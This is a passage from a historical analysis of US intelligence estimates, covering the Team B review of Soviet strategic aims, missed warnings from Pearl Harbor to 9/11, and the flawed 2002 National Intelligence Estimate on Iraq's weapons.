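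Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers "deliberately selected" analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The analysts were to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies had estimated. Nobody asked them, or another panel, whether a good case could be made that those aims were less ambitious.

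The panel had twelve weeks. On 5 November it met the CIA's team, which sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals, professors and former ambassadors. Pipes recalls that a question from his side left the CIA's first speaker with his mouth open, unable to answer. He concedes that the young analysts would have felt intimidated even with a better case. The meeting was therefore a poor test of which side had interpreted the evidence better.

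### What Team B concluded

Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. Most American strategists thought that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only to deter one. The panel thought analysts had relied too much on satellite and electronic data and too little on Soviet history and military writing, which treated nuclear weapons as a means of winning. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority over the United States as part of a drive for world dominance, and that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

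The panel argued that the agencies had played down a series of Soviet weapons and defences. It thought that the Backfire bomber could reach the United States, that the Soviet Union could quickly turn its SS-20 medium-range missile into an ICBM by adding a third stage, and that Soviet civil defence was part of a plan to survive a nuclear war. Garthoff notes that the panel also found it ominous that nobody had detected Soviet work on new ways of finding submarines without sound. The Air Force had reasoned similarly from a lack of evidence when it said that the missing ICBMs were hidden in monasteries.

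### How the claims held up

Garthoff, who had served in the CIA's estimates office, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. The panel expected about 500 Backfires by 1984, but there were 235. The Soviet Union assigned them to targets in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had predicted. It never converted an SS-20 into an ICBM.

One of the failed forecasts was more reasonable than it looks. Team B thought the agencies were wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16s, a mobile ICBM. The Soviet Union deployed none, but Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports from Soviet archives that in the mid-1970s Moscow planned to deploy about 260 by 1985. Moscow later judged the missile unsatisfactory and gave it up in arms talks.

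Missile accuracy mattered most, because a warhead had to land very close to an underground silo to destroy the missile inside. In 1974 the agencies thought that half the warheads from the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles would fall within about 470 metres of their targets. After the 1976 exercise they generally assumed 400 metres. Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres, so the original estimate already overstated Soviet accuracy and the revision overstated it further. For the improved missiles that followed, the agencies assumed 220 to 280 metres, but the Soviet figure was about 350 to 430.

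Podvig thinks Team B influenced the first revision. Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to Soviet flight tests in 1977 and 1978, which went better than expected. Both could be right, because the Soviets were testing the improved missiles.

These figures added to the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a surprise attack might destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. In 1981 the agencies reported that Soviet missiles could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the silos. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991. His figures come mostly from the papers of one Soviet official, and the tests covered a shorter distance than a real attack would have. The missiles would probably have been less accurate over the full distance, which would strengthen his conclusion. Even a successful attack on the silos would have left the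 United States with its missile submarines and many of its bombers.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig finds that Soviet planners spent heavily on missiles, silos and command systems that could survive an American attack, and dropped a guided warhead that would have made a first strike more practical. He finds nothing in the documents suggesting that a first strike was the goal. Soviet officers did write about winning a nuclear war, as Team B pointed out, but armies usually plan to win any war they might have to fight. The panel treated this doctrine as evidence of what Soviet leaders expected to be able to do, but the weapons programmes don't support that inference.

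### The spending estimate

Team B also rejected the idea that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces. In the mid-1970s the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet national income spent on defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, which at first seemed to support a darker view. Pipes writes that this made the threat seem greater, although a higher share could also mean that the same weapons were a heavier burden on a weaker economy.

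From 1976 the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, and officials in the Carter and Reagan administrations cited the figure to argue for larger American military budgets. In 1982 its analysts found that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Over six years, the earlier estimate would have meant total growth of about 30 percent, compared with about 13 percent at the revised rate. Soviet leaders had slowed the growth at about the time Team B was describing a relentless build-up.

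The CIA presented the new figures to Congress in 1983, while the administration was campaigning for more defence spending. According to Garthoff, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning Soviet spending growth. The analysts had corrected an overestimate that suited the government, which is good evidence against politicization in this case. However, the correction got much less publicity than the original claim.

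### Pipes's defence and the Senate's criticism

Pipes answered his critics in 1986. He wrote that CIA officials had told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official view, so nobody should fault him for acting as an advocate. He also complained that journalists and politicians had argued about Team B's motives without asking whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. The complaint was fair, since a biased panel can still be right. His criticism of mirror-imaging still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that the practice continues to distort American assessments. The low estimates of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe were a clear early example of mirror-imaging.

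The main official review was the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought outside review was legitimate, but that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome. It found the two technical panels more useful because each side had listened to the other. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker.

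Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been too low, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them, just as a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to judge which side was correct, although an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

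Wallop was right about the standard, but it counts against both Team B and the later official estimates, which Pipes thought better in every respect than those his panel had criticised. From 1970 to 1977 the number of Soviet warheads was within the agencies' forecast range. From 1978 to 1985 it was below the range, partly because the agencies came to assume arms control would no longer limit the Soviet force. How far Team B contributed is uncertain. Pipes says that the CIA adopted his panel's position on all the essential points, while Garthoff and the Senate committee saw much less change.

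### What a fair second team would need

A second team tests an estimate only if its members could plausibly end up agreeing with it. Moynihan's argument justifies appointing an advocate, who may well find mistakes that the original analysts missed. But when the organisers choose people because they already think the threat is greater than estimated, their reaching that conclusion adds little. Readers should judge such a panel's arguments one by one and not treat its verdict as a second opinion.

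Choosing members more fairly would not have been enough to ensure correct conclusions. The Senate committee praised two panels, including the one on missile accuracy. Team B cited that panel's work to claim that the agencies had underrated Soviet progress, but according to Soviet figures, the agencies had overrated it. Experts can discuss a question civilly and still get it wrong, and the committee couldn't have noticed the error because it looked only at procedure.

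Both teams also need to face the same scoring later. The CIA reviewed its own forecasts in 1976 and 1989, but Team B disbanded within months and never had to account for its predictions in the same way. Before the teams saw each other's drafts, the organisers could have asked both to write down figures, such as the number of Backfires in 1984 or the yearly growth in Soviet spending, and set a date for checking them. A later count of weapons could disprove Team B's forecast of 500 Backfires, but not its claim that within ten years Soviet leaders "may well expect to achieve a degree of military superiority".

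## Attacks and weapons programmes that intelligence missed, 1941–2001

Forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the Soviet missile force, but the United States had years to respond because satellites soon photographed the new silos. Other missed warnings left governments with only hours to respond, or no time at all. Inquiries usually found that someone in government had held useful information beforehand, but it is harder to judge whether anyone could reasonably have recognised its importance.

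### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing more than 2,400 people and sinking or damaging 21 ships. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, which they called Magic. The CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, summarised Congress's inquiry into the attack in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), which lists what the codebreakers and others had learned. In November Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report at least twice a week on the ships in harbour, and to take extra care over secrecy. Other messages told consulates to destroy their codes, which Army and Navy experts later agreed meant war. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet,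 learned that his staff had no reliable information on four Japanese carriers. He accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.

Kimmel had written in February that a surprise attack was possible, and in March two local air commanders had listed an air raid without warning among the dangers. But the Army and the Navy each assumed that the other was on guard. General Walter Short, the Army commander, thought the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel thought the Army would put its radar, guns and fighters on alert. On the evening of 6 December an officer brought Short the transcript of a suspicious telephone call between Honolulu and Japan. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was "too intelligence conscious". The next morning radar detected the Japanese aircraft 130 miles out, and the officer on duty took them for American bombers.

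The congressional committee found "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty" in both Hawaii and Washington, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*. It also criticised how Washington had shared Magic. The Army sent none of it to its commander in Hawaii because it doubted that its own codes were secure. The committee accepted the need for secrecy but thought commanders should have received the substance as estimates. It recommended centralising intelligence, and in 1947 Congress created the CIA.

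The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* gave the explanation that most later writers start from. She called the information that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information "noise", and wrote that there was as much of one as of the other, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Some reports suggested that Japan would attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, so the signals were harder to pick out before the attack than in hindsight. Earlier false alarms had also made America less alert, as the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her argument, and planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

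Noise does not excuse every missed warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models an analyst's decision to warn, finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative. Kimmel's staff noticed the silence but found it reassuring. CIA analysts made the opposite mistake in the 1950s, when they discounted the reassuring lack of construction on Soviet missile sites.

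### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

Soviet ships delivered large quantities of arms to Cuba in the summer of 1962. On 19 September the American agencies judged in a special estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and they thought a submarine base more likely. The first missiles had landed earlier that month, and a U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

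In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) defended the estimate, which his office had drafted. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground and found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Analysts also had good reason to doubt the ground observers, because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved them wrong.

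Kent explained that his colleagues "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". This makes the Soviet decision sound more irrational than it was. Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, but in return the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly undertook to remove its missiles from Turkey. The analysts had correctly recognised that the Soviet Union wanted to protect Castro but, as Kent admitted, they did not ask whether Moscow might think that long-range missiles would protect him better. John McCone, the CIA's director, did expect missiles, because he reasoned that the Soviet Union would not install advanced anti-aircraft weapons in Cuba unless it had something there worth hiding.

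The estimate was wrong, but the evidence for a confident warning did not exist when the agencies wrote it. The evidence they had did justify looking harder, since even a small chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba justified a few flights. Yet for about a month, officials kept the U-2 from flying over the west of the island because they feared another shoot-down.

Kent also rejected the obvious remedy of assuming the worst. He wrote that an analyst who warns of every danger will give congressional investigators little to complain about, but that readers will either stop paying attention or become frightened and choose a disastrous policy.

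### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had received many warnings and knew that both armies had massed at the front lines on an unprecedented scale. It explained the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. The day before the attack, it still called war "low probability", or even lower. At about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October its director, General Eli Zeira, warned that war was coming, but he expected it at 6 p.m. Israel depended on reservists and no longer had time to call them up in an orderly way.

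The Agranat Commission (1974), led by Israel's chief justice, gave three reasons for the failure. Analysts had clung to a belief known as "the conception", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They had interpreted reports to fit this belief. And Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The army relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding off a two-front attack without the reserves.

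Zeira's research department was also the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, so the prime minister had no second opinion. The commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and the army's chief of staff. It cleared the defence minister because he had followed their advice.

Israelis still argue about whether that division of blame was fair, as Oren (2022) describes in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as an ordinary working assumption, since every government has to plan on some view of its enemy. That is true, but a working assumption is safe only if analysts have decided what evidence would make them give it up. The commission found that Zeira had not used all the collection methods available to him,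 and the unused ones might have produced such evidence.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon, partly because it was buying parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a chapter of a presidential inquiry into the later intelligence failure over Iraq.

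Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and had cost perhaps $5–10 billion, according to Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). UN inspectors found a plant that could have given Iraq enough material for a bomb within 18 to 30 months. It used calutrons, giant electromagnets that the United States had built for its own first bomb and later abandoned. When the American bombing campaign began, the target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to *Early Western Assessments*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists.

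President George H. W. Bush had meanwhile suggested in public that Iraq was only months from a bomb. Albright and Hibbs (1991) pointed out in *Hyping the Iraqi bomb* that he did so two days after a poll found that Americans would support a war to prevent one. They were right to object on the evidence available, because Bush had gone far beyond his own agencies' estimate. But the agencies were underestimating the threat that he inflated, and their estimate turned out to be further from the truth than his claim.

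The WMD Commission calls this surprise a humbling discovery that strongly influenced analysts' assessments of Iraq throughout the early 1990s and afterwards. Through the mid-1990s most analysts still thought that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, so the surprise did not lead to an overestimate at once. In October 1997 a joint committee of the agencies judged that Iraq would need five to seven years after a restart to make enough material for a bomb. The committee had no firm evidence of a restart, but said it could not be sure whether one had already happened.

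Analysts had once failed to detect a programme that existed, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. Some came to treat evidence against a weapons programme as proof that Iraq was hiding one. In effect they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, which helped produce the mistaken 2002 estimate. In McClelland's terms, they had lowered their threshold for warning without becoming more accurate, because the agencies were still collecting very little about Iraq.

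### India, 1998

No American agency predicted India's nuclear tests of 11 May 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office in March at the head of a new coalition, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Richelson (2006) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* that a CIA paper of 13 April on the new government barely discussed the subject and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. Indian leaders had told American officials that they would do nothing hasty.

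An earlier American success had made India's 1998 nuclear tests harder to detect. In late 1995 analysts spotted preparations at India's test site in satellite photographs that were "as clear as mud", according to documents that Burr (2013) published. American protests probably helped to stop that test. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, Best (1998) writes that India may also have learned from the protests what American satellites could see. In 1998 the planners told very few people and avoided preparations that would be visible from above. Clark (2021) adds that India staged activity at a distant missile range to draw the satellites away, though the official American reviewer doubted this.

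The reviewer, a retired admiral named David Jeremiah, blamed a "mindset" in which analysts and policymakers assumed that Indian politicians, like Western ones, would drop an awkward campaign promise once in office. He also found that the agencies collected many more photographs than their staff could study, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". He recommended bringing in outside experts on the region and having someone argue the contrary case. Asked whether a warning could have stopped the tests, he said he didn't think so.

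The agencies had received similar advice after India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which also surprised them. Richelson finds the reviews of the two failures strikingly similar. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, the earlier reviewers found that each office had assumed some "other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence of India's intentions. They also complained about "waffling judgments" in a 1972 estimate.

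### September 2001

On 11 September 2001 the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and crashed them, two into the World Trade Center, killing nearly 3,000 people. This time the agencies had given many general warnings. The 9/11 Commission, a bipartisan inquiry that reported in 2004, found that that summer's threat reports were unprecedented in number and severity. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". But few reports gave a time, a place or a method, and most pointed to targets abroad.

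More specific leads were scattered among different offices. By the spring of 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get them onto a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August FBI agents in Minneapolis became alarmed about a flight student, and immigration officers arrested him. Nobody connected these cases in time. The agencies had last updated their joint estimate on terrorism in 1997. The commission thought the most important failure was one of imagination, and also criticised policy, capabilities and management.

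### False alarms and vague warnings

Analysts in 1941, 1962, 1973 and 1998 all thought that the other side would be foolish to act. Best calls this tendency a persistent problem and points out that analysts can be right about the folly and still be surprised. The attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, led to Japan's total defeat. Assuming that adversaries are bolder than they look would have helped in each of those years, but it would have made the missile estimates of 1957 even worse.

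False alarms also discredit the people who warn. In the spring of 1973 Israel put its forces on alert and called up some reservists because it feared an Egyptian attack, but none came. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had thought war unlikely, as he would again that October, and his authority grew. Nobody could be sure at the time whether the preparations had deterred Egypt or whether Egypt had never been about to attack.

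Most warnings are vague, and officials tend to wait for a clearer one. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people hold back until they are sure it is time to act, and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that military planners should stop counting on a clear signal. One alternative is to prepare partial responses that are modest enough to use on weak evidence. The Agranat Commission thought that Israel should have called up some of its reserves at the beginning of the week before the war, when Arab intentions were still unclear. Partial responses are much harder to prepare when officials don't know which country the attack will happen in, as in the summer of 2001.

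### Betts's argument that reform cannot end failure

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay as memories of the last disaster fade. He wrote that the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies, "create new problems in the course of solving old ones". Betts also thought that the worst failures happened mainly because leaders dismissed correct estimates, so better analysis alone would not prevent such failures.

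His point about new problems fits the record well. After Pearl Harbor, Congress centralised American intelligence because the evidence had been scattered across too many offices. Israel relied on one central assessor in 1973, and everyone else adopted his error. It later strengthened rival research units, but the attack of October 2023 still surprised it. Secrecy involves a similar trade-off. Officials shared Magic too narrowly in 1941, but when American diplomats acted on satellite evidence in 1995, they probably helped India hide its next test. The clearest example is Iraq, where an underestimate in 1990 contributed to an overestimate in 2002.

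Betts's claim about leaders fits these cases less well. Kimmel and Short did dismiss evidence, but in 1962, 1973 and 1998 the analysts reached the wrong conclusion and the leaders mostly believed them. Some reforms also reduce both kinds of error. Satellites corrected the overestimate behind the missile gap and later revealed the Soviet build-up. More translators would have helped in 1941, because several significant Japanese messages were still untranslated when the attack began. More people to study the photographs of India would have helped in 1998. Such measures cost money but don't require an agency to accept more false alarms. Betts is most persuasive about reforms that only change how readily an agency warns.

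### Why the record looks worse than it is

A list of famous failures cannot show how often intelligence fails, because correct predictions get less attention. Kent wrote that the agencies produced 50 to 80 estimates a year and had correctly predicted other governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases. No commission investigated those cases. Similarly, Best mentions only in passing that the agencies had foreseen Pakistan's nuclear tests, which followed India's by about two weeks.

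Inquiries find a fixed belief behind nearly every surprise, which can mislead readers about causes, because analysts also hold fixed beliefs when they are right. The Israeli conception, for example, had led to a correct forecast in the spring of 1973. To judge how dangerous such beliefs are, someone would have to count how often they lead to correct forecasts, which people investigating a disaster have no reason to do.

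Missed attacks are also much more likely than false alarms to lead to an inquiry. Pearl Harbor led to several, while the bomber gap led to a report by one of Eisenhower's aides. An agency that wants to avoid public blame therefore has good reason to warn too often, although a false alarm can also bring blame if it helps to start a war.

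## The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had no stockpiles of either and was not rebuilding the programme. Some of the evidence against an Iraqi nuclear programme was already in American files in 2002, whereas nobody in Washington in 1957 could have known how few missiles the Soviet Union would build.

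### A three-week estimate

In September 2002 Congress was debating whether to authorise a war, but the intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's unconventional weapons. Four Democratic senators asked for one in letters written between 9 and 17 September, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The official in charge of the drafting testified that his team finished in three weeks, when an estimate normally takes months.

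As usual, the drafters compiled much of the text from earlier papers. Analysts met on 25 September to go through the draft. One from the Energy Department told the committee that such work usually involves several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor". A State Department analyst who disagreed with the judgment on drones said he never joined the Air Force's dissent because of the rush. Most analysts thought that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. They were probably right, since they had already argued for well over a year about the most important evidence without settling it.

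### What the agencies judged

In the declassified summary, the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies wrote that Iraq had begun rebuilding its nuclear programme in about December 1998, when UN inspectors left. They thought Iraq would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009, or within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad. Less than two years earlier, the agencies had written that Iraq did not appear to have restarted the programme. The official in charge told the Senate committee that they reached the dates of 2007 to 2009 by adding their earlier figure of five to seven years to 2002.

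The agencies also wrote that Iraq's biological weapons programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War and included mobile laboratories. They judged that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it made in the previous year. They thought that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended" to deliver biological agents, and that such drones could threaten the United States if someone brought them close enough.

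The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in their estimate of when it would have a nuclear weapon. Confidence is supposed to reflect the quality of the evidence, yet the same summary admitted that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, whether he would attack the United States and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. These were arguably the most important questions for senators deciding on a war. The agencies thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being because he feared giving it a stronger reason to invade.

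### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them because such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. A rotor is a thin-walled cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which are used in a bomb, separate from the heavier ones.

On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had little use except for enriching uranium. The next day the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, judged that they were more likely meant for conventional weapons. By 9 May its analysts had found that Iraq had for years used similar tubes as the bodies of an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. Iraq had 66,737 of these similar tubes in 1996.

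The table compares the tubes Iraq ordered with the rocket tubes and with a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The figures come from the Senate committee, and those for Zippe's rotor length come from the CIA's own research.

| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Iraq's rocket tubes | Zippe's centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | similar |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | under 1 mm |
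| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 279–381 mm |

The CIA nevertheless told officials that the tubes matched Zippe's design. Iraq could have machined the walls thinner, but this would have wasted the precision it demanded from manufacturers. According to the WMD Commission, the Energy Department also objected that a centrifuge made from these tubes would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's pre-1991 prototype. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and no country secretly developing a bomb had ever run so many.

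The CIA also had better arguments. Its analysts pointed out that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was ideal, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help. One of those designs had walls more than 3 millimetres thick. The Energy Department replied that nobody had got that design to work beyond a pilot plant. In a test for the CIA, contractors spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The test was some evidence that the tubes could serve as rotors, which every agency already accepted, but it did not show why Iraq wanted them.

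The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional weapons, gave the CIA crucial support by judging that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. Iraq had copied the rocket from the Italian Medusa, which used tubes of the same alloy and size. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. According to the WMD Commission, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that he had twice asked for information on the Medusa and received none.

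The precision Iraq demanded in the tubes did need explaining. American rocket engineers told the committee that the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets, and that an inexperienced engineer might well ask for more precision than necessary. Early in 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used Iraqi paperwork to trace the changes in the specifications to an effort to improve the rocket.

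### How the estimate recorded the split

The estimate said that "most agencies" considered the tubes, along with some other purchases, compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. That majority included the NSA and the agency that handles satellite imagery, which collect intelligence but do not weigh all the evidence on a question. The four agencies that do weigh it split evenly. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy and State departments disagreed. Both departments explained their views at length in the estimate, so a careful reader could have found the disagreement.

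The Energy Department weakened its own position by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme anyway. It based that judgement on other purchases, the movements of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and a report about African uranium that no other agency gave much weight. One of its analysts later told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme.

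Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear conclusion itself. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to preserve the means to build them. But it wrote that the activities American intelligence had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. It refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb because it did not see the necessary work happening. The dissent holds up well because the bureau claimed only that the evidence was inadequate, not that there was no programme. No agency dissented in the key judgments on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

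### Curveball

In the late 1990s the agencies had written that Iraq could have biological weapons, and in 2002 they wrote that it had them. The main reason for the change was the claims of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that made biological agents. Germany's intelligence service handled him and passed on his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The DIA distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it thought that was the analysts' job.

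The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, saying he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. In May 2000 an American official met him for a medical check and noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the Germans were describing him as "out of control". Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts suggested the wall might be temporary, put up to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

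All this was a poor basis for high confidence, though it did not prove that Curveball was lying. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to support him. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw that source's report, which ended up in the estimate. The drafters attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources and called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his descriptions were technically plausible.

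A stronger warning came at about the time the drafters were finishing. Over lunch, a German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief told colleagues but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agencies had other good sources. At a meeting on 19 December, one of his officers argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The aide who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary.

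The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and warned its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations. McLaughlin does not remember a warning, and Tenet says they never discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

Evidence gathered after the invasion contradicted Curveball's story. He had said that the mobile programme began in 1995, but his employer had fired him that year. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories had used.

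### Tanker trucks, uranium and a drone

The judgment that Iraq was making chemical weapons again relied mainly on satellite photographs of a type of tanker truck that had carried such weapons in the 1980s. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that the number of trips meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have made more in the past year. This is a clear case of layering, because each step was uncertain and relied on the one before. Tanker trucks can also carry water for fighting fires. The apparent increase in traffic began in March 2002, the same month the United States expanded its satellite coverage, so it may have been partly a result of taking more photographs. Curveball's reports on biological weapons helped to persuade some chemical weapons analysts who had doubts about large stockpiles.

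The uranium claim came from a foreign service's reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium. The drafters wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium in the body of the estimate, but not in its key judgments. The State Department's bureau called the African claims "highly dubious", but in the rush its comment ended up in the section on tubes. Days after the agencies finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies for months. President George W. Bush repeated a British version of the claim on 28 January 2003, before the CIA had checked whether the documents were genuine. When the IAEA received them, it quickly saw that they were forgeries, one of which gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that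 day was a Friday.

Air Force intelligence dissented on the drone because the aircraft's small size suggested that it was mainly for reconnaissance. The fear of an attack on the United States arose from an Iraqi buyer's order for autopilots and software with maps of the United States. The buyer said that he had not meant to order the maps and that the seller's website had offered the products together. A CIA analyst thought he was lying, but then found that an earlier version of the website had offered them together. Several analysts wanted to soften the statement that the order "strongly" suggested an interest in American targets. Tenet heard of their concern only after the meeting to approve the estimate, and he left the word in.

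### The public white paper

The CIA also published an unclassified version that month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The table shows some of the changes the Senate committee found.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some agents | Iraq has some agents, "potentially" for use against the United States |
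| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100–500 tonnes | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy and State departments named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Nuclear programme | State Department's dissent | "Most analysts" think Iraq is rebuilding it |
| Drone | Air Force's dissent | "Most analysts" think it is for biological agents |

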